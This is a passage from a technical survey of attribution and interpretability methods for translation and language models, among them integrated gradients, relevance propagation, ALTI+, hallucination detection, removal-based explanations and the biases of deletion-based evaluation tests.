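An analyst can detect this error without knowing the correct score for each word, because the exact scores must add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. If they total 0.8 when the model's score changed by 1, the calculation needs more points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5 percent, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a recurrent English–German translator because the network was so nonlinear. In their example, the method attributed "und" mostly to "and" and "Morgen" mostly to "morning", which is evidence only that the attributions are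 plausible.

Sundararajan et al. (2017) justified integrated gradients with axioms such as completeness because they couldn't find an experiment that separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test input. They also argued that it was the only path method to treat interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves that the method is unique under four other sets of axioms. Such proofs narrow the choice of method, but they can't establish that its scores are faithful to a particular translation model.

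### The baseline and the single score per word

For images, a black picture is a natural baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend replacing each word's vector with zeros, and for translation they zeroed everything except the start and end markers. No real word has an all-zero vector, so the model has never seen such an input. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of zeros naturally represents a word with no importance.

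The choice of baseline can change a word's score completely. If the baseline in the example above were 1 instead of 0, the word's score would fall from 1 to 0, since f(2) and f(1) are equal. Both scores are correct, but the first measures the word's effect relative to no evidence, and the second relative to evidence that was already sufficient.

The way an analyst merges the scores for the numbers in a word's vector also matters. The usual options are to add them or to take the length of the vector they form (the square root of the sum of their squares). Suppose two words have only two scores each:

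| Word | Scores | Sum | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.28 |

B ranks first by sum and A by length. The sum keeps the sign, so it can distinguish words that supported the output from words that counted against it. With integrated gradients, it also preserves completeness. The length loses both properties. Sarti and colleagues used lengths in their study of gender bias, which includes the mistranslated Dutch sentence. The score of 0.13 for "leraar" therefore measures how strongly the noun affected "zijn", but not in which direction.

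### Relevance propagation from the output to source and prefix

The Dutch example also raises the question of how much of a translated word comes from the source and how much from the prefix. Gradient lengths are poorly suited to measuring this split because they have no fixed total. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) adapted layer-wise relevance propagation, a method from computer vision that keeps the total constant, in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*.

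The method sets the relevance of the predicted word to 1 and passes it down one layer at a time. Each unit hands on its relevance to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. In the variant that Voita and colleagues used, only positive contributions count:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺

Here zᵢⱼ is what unit i adds to unit j, and the plus sign means that negative values become zero. The formula leaves out a constant term. If a unit with relevance 0.6 receives 3, 1 and −2 from three inputs, those inputs get relevance 0.45, 0.15 and 0, which still adds up to 0.6.

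In a translator, relevance travels down through the decoder, and at each decoder layer some of it passes through cross-attention into the encoder. The encoder's share ends at the source words and the rest ends at the prefix, so the two shares add up to 1. Voita and colleagues used a linear approximation for attention weights and layer normalisation (a rescaling step), which don't fit the simple rule.

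The experiments used transformers trained on between 1 million and 30 million English–French sentence pairs, and averaged the results over 1,000 test pairs with the same source and output lengths, typically 20 and 23 tokens. The source share fell as the translation went on and dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence token. This makes sense, since a longer prefix narrows down what can come next and the model must also keep the sentence fluent. Models with more training data relied more on the source and concentrated their relevance on fewer source words.

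They also gave the model the beginning of an unrelated sentence as its prefix. Even a single unrelated token caused a large drop in the source share at every later position.

One suspected cause is exposure bias. In training, the model sees only correct prefixes, but in use it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. Voita and colleagues tested minimum risk training, which avoids this mismatch by having the model generate whole translations and penalising the bad ones. Of the models they compared, the one trained this way kept the highest source share after a random prefix. Replacing 10 percent of the words in the training prefixes with random words also raised the source share, while doing the same to the source sentences lowered it. These results match what one would expect, which is some evidence that the measure tracks real reliance on the source.

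There are good reasons to treat the shares as approximate. The authors rejected a variant that also counted negative contributions because its heat maps did not look reasonable to them, which is a test of plausibility. Voita warns in the blog post *Source and Target Contributions to NMT Predictions* (2020) that the method can be inaccurate for individual predictions, for instance by underestimating small contributions. The authors therefore don't claim that the source usually contributes a particular percentage. Their comparisons between models are more trustworthy, because a constant bias in the method would affect both models.

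### ALTI+ and contributions within a layer

*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) presents ALTI+, a method that gives scores for individual translations. ALTI+ extends an earlier technique, Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions, to encoder-decoder models. It needs only the quantities that the model computes while translating.

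The method begins with a single attention layer. The layer's output for a position is a sum of vectors, one for each token it attends to, plus the vector that bypasses the attention (the residual connection). In a decoder's cross-attention, the bypassing vector carries the information from the prefix. ALTI+ measures how close each of these vectors is to the whole output. With y for the output, tⱼ for the vector from token j, and ‖·‖ for the sum of absolute values, the contribution is

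cⱼ = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − tⱼ‖) / Σₖ max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − tₖ‖)

The earlier "Katze" example shows the effect. Suppose that the prefix supplies the vector (2, 2), and leave out layer normalisation:

| Part | Attention weight | Vector added | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| die | 0.08 | (0.08, 0) | 0.01 |
| Katze | 0.61 | (2.44, 1.22) | 0.46 |
| schläft | 0.08 | (0, 0.25) | 0.03 |
| end of sentence | 0.22 | (0, 0) | 0 |
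| prefix | none | (2, 2) | 0.50 |

The output y is about (4.52, 3.47), so ‖y‖ is 7.99. "Katze" is 4.33 away from it, which leaves 3.66, or 46 percent of the total. The end-of-sentence token gets nothing despite its weight, and the prefix, which doesn't appear in an attention map, gets half.

### ALTI+ and contributions across layers

By the last encoder layer, the vector at the position of "Katze" also contains information from other words. To account for this mixing, ALTI+ multiplies the tables of contributions from successive layers. If "Katze" contributes 80 percent of a vector in one layer, and that vector contributes 50 percent of another in the next layer, "Katze" contributes 40 percent of the second vector through this path. The method adds up the contributions from all paths between an input word and the output.

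In the decoder, information from the source can arrive directly through cross-attention or indirectly through vectors that absorbed it in a lower layer. For decoder layer l, the source contributions are

Rˡ = Pˡ · Rˡ⁻¹ + Sˡ · E

where P holds the contributions from the decoder positions below, S those from cross-attention, and E those of the source words to the encoder's output. Suppose that cross-attention supplies half of every vector in a two-layer decoder. The source share is 0.5 after the first layer and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 after the second. The prefix keeps the other 0.25.

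In a German–English model, ALTI+ attributed only 41 percent of each final encoder vector to the word at that position. For M2M-100, which produced the Dutch mistranslation, the figure was just over 47 percent. An attention map labels each column with a single source word, but by these figures, more than half of the vector that column represents comes from elsewhere in the sentence.

In the fifth of six decoder layers, the cross-attention contributions gave an alignment error rate of 38.8 percent, compared with 47.7 percent for attention weights and 41.4 percent for an earlier method based on vector length. Ferrando and Costa-jussà had already reached 39.3 percent on the same test sentences by ignoring the attention weights on the final full stop and the end-of-sentence token, so most of the improvement over attention weights seems to come from discarding those two.

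Ferrando and colleagues also strengthened the explanation for such weights, which had previously rested on one sentence. Across a test set, attention to the end-of-sentence token correlated strongly with the prefix's contribution in almost every layer. Some correlation is inevitable because putting weight on a near-zero vector increases the prefix's relative contribution, but this is the mechanism the explanation proposes.

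The relevance study seems to contradict this, because it found that the source's end-of-sentence token influenced translations much more than other tokens did. Both results can be true, because relevance propagation attributes influence to the original token even when the encoder has moved its information into other words' vectors, while the contributions within a cross-attention layer measure the influence of the vector at the token's own position. The studies also used different language pairs.

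ALTI+ leaves out the feed-forward parts of each layer and the final step that turns a vector into word probabilities. It measures what went into the last decoder vector, so its scores would be the same for every candidate word at that step. Gradient methods can explain each candidate word separately.

### Detecting translations detached from the source

The source share could help detect when a translation model hallucinates, meaning that it writes fluent or repetitive text with little connection to the source. When Ferrando and colleagues provoked hallucinations by inserting an unknown-word token into the prefix, the source share fell. However, these artificial hallucinations may not resemble natural ones.

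In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on natural errors from a German–English transformer. Earlier researchers had picked out 3,415 suspicious translations from 1.8 million, and professional annotators had judged 323 of them to be hallucinations and 1,044 to contain lesser errors. For each translation, Dale's team averaged the ALTI+ source share over all output tokens and treated a low average as a sign of a likely hallucination.

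They compared this detector with seven others. AUC is the percent chance that a detector ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random translation that isn't a hallucination. Precision is the percentage of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the threshold is low enough to catch 90 percent of all hallucinations. "Fully detached" translations have no content that the source supports.

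| Detector | Fully detached: precision | Fully detached: AUC | All: precision | All: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator's own log-probability | 31.0 | 93.5 | 13.9 | 83.0 |
| ALTI+ source share | 67.4 | 98.7 | 12.5 | 84.9 |
| COMET-QE | 6.0 | 66.1 | 14.2 | 70.2 |
| LASER | 20.8 | 91.2 | 14.4 | 79.4 |
| LaBSE | 70.3 | 98.5 | 25.9 | 91.7 |
| XNLI | 60.4 | 98.7 | 24.1 | 90.9 |
| chrF, with a reference | 16.6 | 89.6 | 14.4 | 75.4 |
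| COMET, with a reference | 12.6 | 87.7 | 19.2 | 83.4 |

The first two detectors need only the translation model. COMET-QE is a separate model that estimates translation quality. LASER and LaBSE turn the source and the translation into vectors and compare them, and the XNLI detector estimates whether each sentence follows from the other. The last two compare the output with a human translation, which wouldn't exist in normal use.

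The source share had more than twice the precision of log-probability at detecting fully detached translations, and came close to LaBSE. It did much worse at detecting hallucinations of all kinds. Its precision of 12.5 percent was barely better than flagging every translation, which would have given 9.5 percent, the proportion of hallucinations in the collection. Dale and colleagues note that averaging is a likely cause, since a translation that goes wrong only halfway through can still have a reasonable average source share. The precision figures come from a collection of suspicious translations and could be quite different in ordinary use, where hallucinations are much rarer.

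Dale and colleagues then generated ten alternative translations for each of 200 source sentences by randomly switching off parts of the network, and kept the one with the highest source share. Annotators rated 49 percent of the selected translations correct, up from 20 percent for the originals. Selecting with COMET-QE instead gave 54 percent, and with LaBSE 56 percent. All three methods cut the hallucination rate by a factor of 2.5 to 3. Selecting with LaBSE left the fewest hallucinations, but developers without such external models for their language pair can get most of the benefit from the translator alone.

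Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, built another hallucination detector from token contributions. On English–Chinese and German–English data, it beat strong classifiers based on quality estimation or large pretrained models.

These results are better evidence of faithful attribution than word alignment is, because they don't depend on the scores matching human intuitions about which word translates which. But a detector only needs the total for the source to be roughly right, so it can succeed even if the attribution method divides that total wrongly among the source words.

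### Inseq and contrastive attribution

Inseq, a library that Sarti and colleagues released in 2023, provides many of these methods through one interface. It works with encoder-decoder and decoder-only models from the Transformers library, and a basic analysis takes a few lines of code. It offers saliency, input times gradient and integrated gradients, along with attention weights and methods that remove parts of the input. It can also attribute a text that the analyst supplies instead of the model's own output, such as the translation the model should have produced.

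Inseq also supports contrastive attribution, which Sarti and colleagues credit to Yin and Neubig. An ordinary attribution for "she" includes everything that made a pronoun likely at that point, and much of this would have favoured "he" as well. A contrastive attribution explains the difference between two candidates:

f = p(she | source, prefix) − p(he | source, prefix)

Words that raise both probabilities equally cancel out, and the remaining scores indicate what favoured one pronoun over the other.

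Sarti and colleagues used this kind of comparison to study gender bias. The Turkish pronoun "o" can mean "he", "she" or "it". They put 49 occupations into the sentence "O bir …" ("He/She is a …") and had a Turkish–English model translate it. The model chose "she" for 5 of the 49 and never chose a gender-neutral form. The difference in probability between "he" and "she" correlated fairly well with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States (Kendall's |τ| = 0.44), but the probability of the chosen pronoun alone did not correlate with how uneven the occupation's gender split was (0.01).

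The attribution scores were less informative. Sarti and colleagues subtracted the scores for one pronoun from those for the other. For the occupation word, which one would expect to carry the stereotype, τ was close to zero with saliency and input times gradient, and 0.17, not statistically significant, with integrated gradients. The scores for the Turkish pronoun did correlate significantly under two of the three methods (0.23 and 0.22), though the pronoun is the same in every sentence. The experiment thus supports comparing two candidates, but most of that support comes from the probabilities, which don't require attribution.

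The Dutch example is a more direct test. Sarti and colleagues replaced "leraar" in the prefix with "leerkracht", a gender-neutral word for a teacher, and compared the results, with the correct "haar" as the pronoun. The probability at that position was 0.20 higher, and the noun's score for the pronoun was 0.18 higher. This supports the hypothesis that the pronoun depends on the noun the model has just written. It's only one sentence, but changing the noun gives stronger evidence than the original scores. Sarti and colleagues advise against using the library's explanations in high-risk or user-facing settings.

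### Disagreement between methods

Most of these methods date from 2017 to 2022, and recent attribution research has largely moved to decoder-only models. In their 2025 survey, Palikhe and colleagues list only two feature-attribution studies among their examples for encoder-decoder models.

The choice of method strongly affects which links appear strongest in an encoder-decoder translator. *Quantifying the Overlap* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer, 2025) compared attention, saliency and value-zeroing maps for the same translations in four language pairs, keeping only the strongest link in each row. Only 22 to 25 percent of the attention links also appeared in the saliency map, while 57 to 67 percent appeared in the map from value zeroing, which blanks out a token's value vector inside the network. The maps can't all be right about which link is strongest, but low agreement doesn't show which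 one is wrong. Attention and value zeroing may agree because they examine the same component. Testing how useful the maps are is a more informative way to choose between methods. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) found that most gradient methods helped a student translator less than attention did.

Even a single method can rank the prompt tokens differently for the same output, depending on which quantity of the output token it is used to explain. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, a decoder-only model, as it answered 120 factual questions in up to 16 tokens. The rankings correlated at only 0.57 between the logit and the log-probability, and at 0.47 between the log-probability and the probability, where 1 would mean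 identical rankings. The second correlation was low even though a probability and its logarithm always put candidate words in the same order.

How the prefix was treated had a similar effect. When every token could receive a score, the model's earlier output received 29 percent of the total and the question 25 percent. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens. Nguyen then held the prefix fixed and scored only the prompt. The new ranking of prompt tokens correlated at 0.63 with the old one, and on average about half of the top five changed.

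Nguyen illustrates the danger with a hypothetical summariser that has invented a fact. The developer sees high scores on the summary's preceding words and low scores on the document, and wrongly concludes that the document played no part. The scores only indicate that the preceding words helped predict the next one. To find what in the document led to the error, the developer should hold those words fixed and score the document alone. This example doesn't undermine the hallucination detector, because Dale and colleagues didn't rely on a single map. They compared source shares across thousands of translations and checked them against human judgements.

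Completeness can fail as well. OLMoE sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and the selection can change abruptly along the path from the baseline to the real input. The median gap between the summed scores and the actual change was 121 percent with 50 points on the path and still 47 percent with 200. Keeping the selection fixed reduced the gap at 200 points to 17 percent. Even so, the rankings beat random ones in a deletion test for 91 percent of output tokens. The size of the gap was only weakly related to how well a ranking did, so completeness is useful for checking the arithmetic but a poor guide to the quality of the ranking.

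### Scores that hide interactions

A list of scores can't show how words interact. One translation model might output the German "starb" ("died") only when both "kicked" and "bucket" are present, so that its score for "starb" is f = a × b, where a and b are 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. In another model, each word might contribute half on its own, so that f = (a + b)/2. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives each word 0.5 in both models, but removing "bucket" lowers f from 1 to 0 in the first and only to 0.5 in the second.

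When inputs interact, the division of credit between them is also partly a matter of convention. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with values of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while a Shapley method gives half to each. They call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective" and acknowledge that their method does not address interactions or the logic of the network.

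### Passes per output token

The methods differ enormously in the computation they need. A forward pass runs the model once, and a backward pass carries gradients or relevance back to the input. If the analyst treats each output token separately, the counts are:

| Method | Forward passes per token | Backward passes per token | Total for 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency or input times gradient | 1 | 1 | 40 |
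| Integrated gradients, 100 points | 100 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Integrated gradients, 1,000 points | 1,000 | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| Relevance propagation | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| ALTI+ | 1 for the whole translation | 0 | 1 |

A program can run many of these passes in parallel and reuse forward passes. A relevance pass takes more computation than an ordinary gradient pass, and ALTI+ adds its own calculations for every layer and pair of tokens. Dale and colleagues chose ALTI+ over relevance propagation because it required less computation. Contrastive attribution adds almost no computation if the analyst takes the gradient of the difference directly, since one forward pass yields both probabilities. Subtracting the maps of two complete translations doubles the computation.

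## Removing parts of the input and watching the output change

Gradients describe how an output responds to very small changes in the input. Removal methods make a larger change by deleting or replacing a word or sentence, then run the model again. Most don't need access to the model's internals, so they also work on a commercial translator that returns only text.

### A black-box method for translation

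Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, designed a method for models whose output is itself a sequence. It has four steps:

1. Produce varied inputs. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence into a vector and rebuilds it, adds random noise to the vector. The rebuilt sentences resemble the original but differ in some of their words.
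2. Record the outputs. The analyst runs the translator on every variant, usually 50 or 100 of them.
3. Estimate the links. For each word of the original output, a logistic regression predicts whether that word appears in a variant's translation, given which of the original input words the variant contains.
4. Group the links. An optimisation program divides the input and output words into clusters, cutting as little link weight as possible.

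The regression in the third step is

p(output word j appears) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σᵢ θᵢⱼ φᵢ))

where φᵢ is 1 if the variant contains input word i and 0 if it doesn't. A large positive θᵢⱼ means that output word j tends to disappear when input word i does. The regression also estimates how uncertain each θᵢⱼ is, and the clustering takes this into account. One weakness is that φ records only which original words remain. When the autoencoder changes "looked forward to his class" to "looked forward to his history", the regression can't separate the effect of losing "class" from the effect of gaining "history".

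Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested the method by planting a known bias in a translator's training data. They took about 6,000 English–French sentence pairs in which the French was informal, for example because it used "tu" for "you", and put "However" at the start of the English side. They added a million pairs without that word and trained the translator on the mixture. Given "However, you might think this is good", the translator produced a sentence that began "Tu peux penser". The method linked "However" strongly to "tu" and "peux", a connection that French grammar does not explain. When they removed "However", the translator switched to the formal register.

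This is good evidence of faithfulness, because the researchers knew what the explanation should show before they ran it, but it covers only one crude bias. In a broader test on a pronunciation dictionary, the method linked letters to sounds for 100 words that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had aligned by hand. Its alignment error rate was about ten percentage points higher than that of a specialised aligner trained on the whole dictionary.

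### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

The simplest removal method deletes one unit at a time, where a unit may be a word, a phrase or a sentence. If S measures how strongly the model supports its original output, the leave-one-out score of unit s is

LOOₛ = S(x) − S(x without s)

Deleting one part of the input at a time can miss parts that matter when any one of them is enough to produce the same output. Suppose a translation model chooses the feminine German noun "Lehrerin" for "teacher" only if the source contains "Mrs" or "her". If the source contains both, deleting either word changes nothing because the other remains. Both words therefore score 0, although together they determine the gender.

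Shapley values solve this by considering every combination of the other units. With n units in total, and A standing for each possible subset of the others, the value of unit s is

φₛ = Σ_A [|A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n!] · [S(A with s) − S(A)]

With these weights, the value is the average effect of adding s when the units are added one at a time in random order. In the example, adding "Mrs" before "her" raises the probability of "Lehrerin" from 0 to 1, and adding it after "her" has no effect. The two words therefore each have a value of 0.5, and these values add up to the whole change.

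Testing every subset of the input units requires a separate model run for each one. With twenty units and a tenth of a second per run, the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 runs take 29 hours, while the 20 runs of leave-one-out take two seconds.

### Working from sentences down to phrases

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents MExGen, a framework that makes removal practical for long inputs by scoring large units first and then dividing only the important ones. For an article of 20 sentences with 20 words each, leaving out one word at a time would take 400 runs. Leaving out one sentence at a time takes 20. If the analyst then splits the top three sentences into four phrases each, the second round has 17 sentences and 12 phrases to leave out, which brings the total to 49 runs. However, a sentence can score misleadingly low in the first round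 and so never be divided.

Within each round, MExGen can use leave-one-out, L-SHAP or C-LIME. For all three, the number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of units. L-SHAP approximates Shapley values by considering only combinations of nearby units. With one neighbour on each side, a unit has four combinations of neighbours, and the model runs on each combination with and without the unit. Twenty units therefore require at most 160 runs. C-LIME fits a linear model to random variants of the input, perhaps ten per unit, and changes only a few units at once to keep the variants close to the original.

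Removal also raises the problem of how to score the new output. A classifier's label has a probability that an analyst can track, but a summariser may respond to a missing sentence by writing a different summary. MExGen therefore uses what its authors call a scalarizer, a function that turns the output into a single number. If the model reports probabilities, the scalarizer can be the average log-probability of the original output y, which has ℓ tokens, given the changed input x′:

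S(x′) = (1/ℓ) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x′)

Suppose a model gives the two tokens of its output probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and deleting a sentence from the input lowers the first to 0.2. The average log-probability falls from −0.46 to −1.15, so the sentence's leave-one-out score is 0.69.

When a provider returns only text, the scalarizer compares the new output with the original. BERTScore, for example, matches words in the two outputs by how similar their vectors are. In one news summary, C-LIME with BERTScore linked "motorway" to "M54", a British road. Simple string matching would have missed this link.

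Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on three encoder-decoder models, two for summarisation and one for question answering. They removed the highest-ranked units, up to 20 percent of the tokens, and measured the area under the curve of the resulting change. Higher is better, but only numbers in the same row are comparable:

| Data and model | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME | PartitionSHAP |
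|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, DistilBART | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 10.7 |
| XSum, Flan-UL2 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBART | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 59.4 |

PartitionSHAP, the default for text in a widely used Shapley library, groups tokens into clusters. C-LIME led or tied in four of the five rows. Leave-one-out came within 1.5 points of the best method for DistilBART and Flan-T5-Large, but fell about three points behind on Flan-UL2, where PartitionSHAP also beat it. Leave-one-out is the simplest method and is probably good enough for many purposes. Scoring sentences without going on to score words may also be enough, since *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that MExGen's sentence-level scores were much more useful than its word-level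 scores for predicting a model's answers to other questions.

### Removing a token inside the network

Deleting a word from the input also changes how the remaining words attend to each other, so the measured effect mixes the loss of the word's information with this redirection of attention. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, avoid this with value zeroing. They set the value vector of token j to zero in every head of one layer and leave the queries and keys alone, so the attention weights in that layer stay the same. They then recompute the layer's output for token i and compare it with the original output by cosine distance:

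Cᵢⱼ = 1 − (oᵢ · oᵢ′) / (‖oᵢ‖ ‖oᵢ′‖)

Here oᵢ is the original output vector, oᵢ′ is the output with token j's value zeroed, and ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

Mohebbi and colleagues designed the score for encoder layers, but the same calculation works for cross-attention. In the "Katze" example, which leaves out the later parts of the layer, the original output was (4.52, 3.47). Zeroing "Katze" changes it to (2.08, 2.25), a cosine distance of 0.014 from the original. Zeroing "schläft" gives a distance of only 0.0006, and zeroing the end-of-sentence token gives exactly 0, although its attention weight was 0.22. After rescaling so that the source scores sum to one, "Katze" gets about 95 percent. In a real layer, value zeroing also captures the effect of the feed-forward part, which ALTI+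 leaves out.

The main experiments used BERT, an encoder-only model, on sentences where one word determines the grammar. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the plural "pictures" requires "do" instead of "does". Value zeroing gave such words more weight than the other layer-level scores did, while raw attention gave them less than random scores would have. Mohebbi and colleagues also blanked out each input word and measured the drop in the probability of the correct answer. The rank correlation between these drops and the value-zeroing scores was 0.26 for the original BERT and 0.31 after further training on the task. These correlations were the highest of any method compared, and attention's were slightly negative. But they are still weak, so value zeroing is only a rough guide to what happens when a word is removed.

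*Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) extends value zeroing to encoder-decoder speech models, and Nourbakhsh and colleagues applied it to the encoder-decoder translators Marian-MT and mBART. Value zeroing is slow because it needs a separate calculation for every token it removes. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) timed several methods on film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, a decoder-only model. Value zeroing took 45.2 seconds per review, compared with 6.45 for integrated gradients with 16 steps and 0.31 for attention.

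### Replacing repeated queries with a trained surrogate

Removal also becomes expensive when an analyst explains many outputs from a paid service. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, make nearly all the queries during a training stage. They collect prompts and responses from the language model and use them to train an energy-based model, a network that outputs one number, the energy E, which should be low when a prompt and a response belong together. For contrast, they also train it on responses written by people or other models, and on pairs in which part of the prompt or response comes from a different example.

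They then train a small interpreter network to select the prompt sentences that matter for a chosen output sentence. It minimises

L = E(selected sentences, target) − E(other sentences, target) + λ · (amount selected)

A good selection is small and fits the target sentence well, while the sentences left out fit it badly. Once trained, the interpreter produces an explanation in one pass, without querying the language model. Training took 20,000 queries, whereas the version of LIME in the comparison needed 1,000 per prompt, so this method needs fewer in total after 20 prompts.

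The main test asked two decoder-only models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, to write biographies from lists of facts. Rezaee and colleagues ran each model again with only the selected facts, then with only the remaining facts, and scored how well each new text preserved the target sentence. The gap is the first score minus the second, so higher is better. They measured preservation by whether the new text entails the target sentence, by the similarity of sentence vectors, and by the probability that the model gives to the original sentence:

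| Explanation | Gemma: entailment | Llama: entailment | Llama: similarity | Llama: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 0.228 | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, text only | 0.250 | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| String matching | 0.180 | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| The model's own ratings | 0.289 | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random | −0.283 | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

The surrogate came close to LIME when measured by entailment. Rezaee and colleagues write that it outperformed the models' own ratings of which facts mattered, but it did so only for Llama. Gemma's own ratings had a larger gap than the surrogate's. The choice of measure affects the results even more. String matching, which just looks for overlapping words, selected the same sentences under both measures, yet among the non-random methods in the table it has the smallest gap for Llama by entailment and the largest by probability.

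Rezaee and colleagues describe their method as observational, not causal. The interpreter learns which prompt sentences usually go with a given kind of output sentence, and these can differ from the ones the language model used for a particular output.

### Causal effects and faithful explanations

The main argument for removal is that it is an experiment. If an analyst changes only one part of the input to a deterministic model and the output changes, the change in the input caused it. For a model that samples randomly, the analyst can average over repeated runs. But the experiment measures the effect of removing a word, while a faithful explanation has to describe how the model used that word when it was present.

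The two can differ when the shortened input is unlike anything in the training data. Adding more noise to the autoencoder turned "Students said they looked forward to his class" into "What having they: visit to his language?" A translation model's response to that sentence reveals little about how it handled the original. The masking experiment by Li and colleagues showed how large such distortions can be. Researchers can reduce the problem by using less noise, changing fewer units at a time or having a language model fill the gap with something natural. But a natural replacement has its own meaning, which may affect the output. Value zeroing keeps the attention weights of one layer fixed, but the altered vector may still be unusual for the layers above it.

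Redundancy is a problem even when every variant is a normal sentence, as the "Mrs" and "her" example shows. Shapley values are the standard way to handle it, but the versions that are practical to compute only partly do so. L-SHAP considers only combinations of neighbouring units, so it misses the redundancy when two sentences at opposite ends of an article state the same fact. C-LIME can remove both sentences, but rarely does. If each variant changes two of twenty units at random, there are 190 possible pairs, so a set of 200 variants will include any particular pair about once. Redundancy might explain why leave-one-out did worse than C-LIME and L-SHAP on Flan-UL2, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test this directly.

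A language model can also supply a deleted fact from memory. If a prompt gives a famous physicist's birthplace and the analyst deletes it, the model may still write the correct city. This is another form of redundancy, but the second copy is in the model's weights, so changing the prompt can't remove it. Rezaee and colleagues use memory to explain why the entailment score was still 0.512 for Llama and 0.572 for Gemma after they removed the facts that the surrogate had selected. The scoring method may also account for part of these scores, because it ignores the "neutral" verdict and forces a choice between entailment and contradiction. A biography that never mentions the birthplace could therefore still get a middling score.

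Changing a fact is often more informative than deleting it. If we replace the birthplace with a different city and the generated biography changes to match, the model must have taken the city from the prompt. Sarti and colleagues used the same approach when they replaced "leraar" with a gender-neutral noun. A large effect from a natural change is therefore strong evidence that a part of the input mattered, but finding no effect after deleting it is only weak evidence that it didn't.

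### What deletion tests reward

Lyu and colleagues note that deletion tests favour methods that work by deletion. Huang and Chan note that value zeroing should in theory set the upper limit in deletion tests that measure changes in probability. Similarly, in two of three comparisons in the MExGen experiments, explanations generally did best when the test used the same scalarizer that had produced them.

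Testing explanations with a different measure from the one used to produce them removes some of this advantage. C-LIME explanations based on BERTScore could still beat PartitionSHAP explanations based on log-probability when the test used log-probability. Removal methods also don't always score higher. In a test of how often deletion changed the predicted class, value zeroing averaged 0.286 and attention 0.276 on Llama, but on Mistral 7B attention averaged 0.302 and value zeroing 0.283. Both tests still rely on deletion. Planting a cause such as "However" in the training data avoids this bias, because the researchers then know the right answer.

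Another flaw in some deletion tests is that they compare explanations after removing different amounts of text. "Soft" tests keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score and replace the vectors of the other words with zeros. This is meant to be gentler than deleting all the low-ranked words, but a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text. Huang and Chan ran such a test on film reviews with Llama. The score measures how well the kept words preserve the model's output:

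| Method | Preservation score | Average number of words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.138 | 62 |
| Random scores | 0.132 | 80 |
| Saliency | 0.087 | 21 |
| Attention | 0.052 | 17 |
| Value zeroing | 0.032 | 8 |

Random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own combination of gradients and attention, apparently because they kept the most words.

Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. For example, a method that gives four words scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.09 would keep 31 percent of them on average. With α = 0.5, the scores become 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, and the method would keep 50 percent on average. The words' ranking by score stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 5 to 95 percent and calculate the area under the resulting curve.

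With this correction, random scores were the worst at preserving the output on both Llama and Mistral, averaged over five datasets. The companion test, which removes the important words and measures how much the output changes, separated the methods from random scores much less clearly. On one of the two models, random scores averaged 0.779, slightly above attention at 0.768 and value zeroing at 0.766. Grad-ELLM had the highest average in this test on both models, but Huang and Chan had used the same kind of test to choose its number of layers for each dataset and model, which gave it an advantage.

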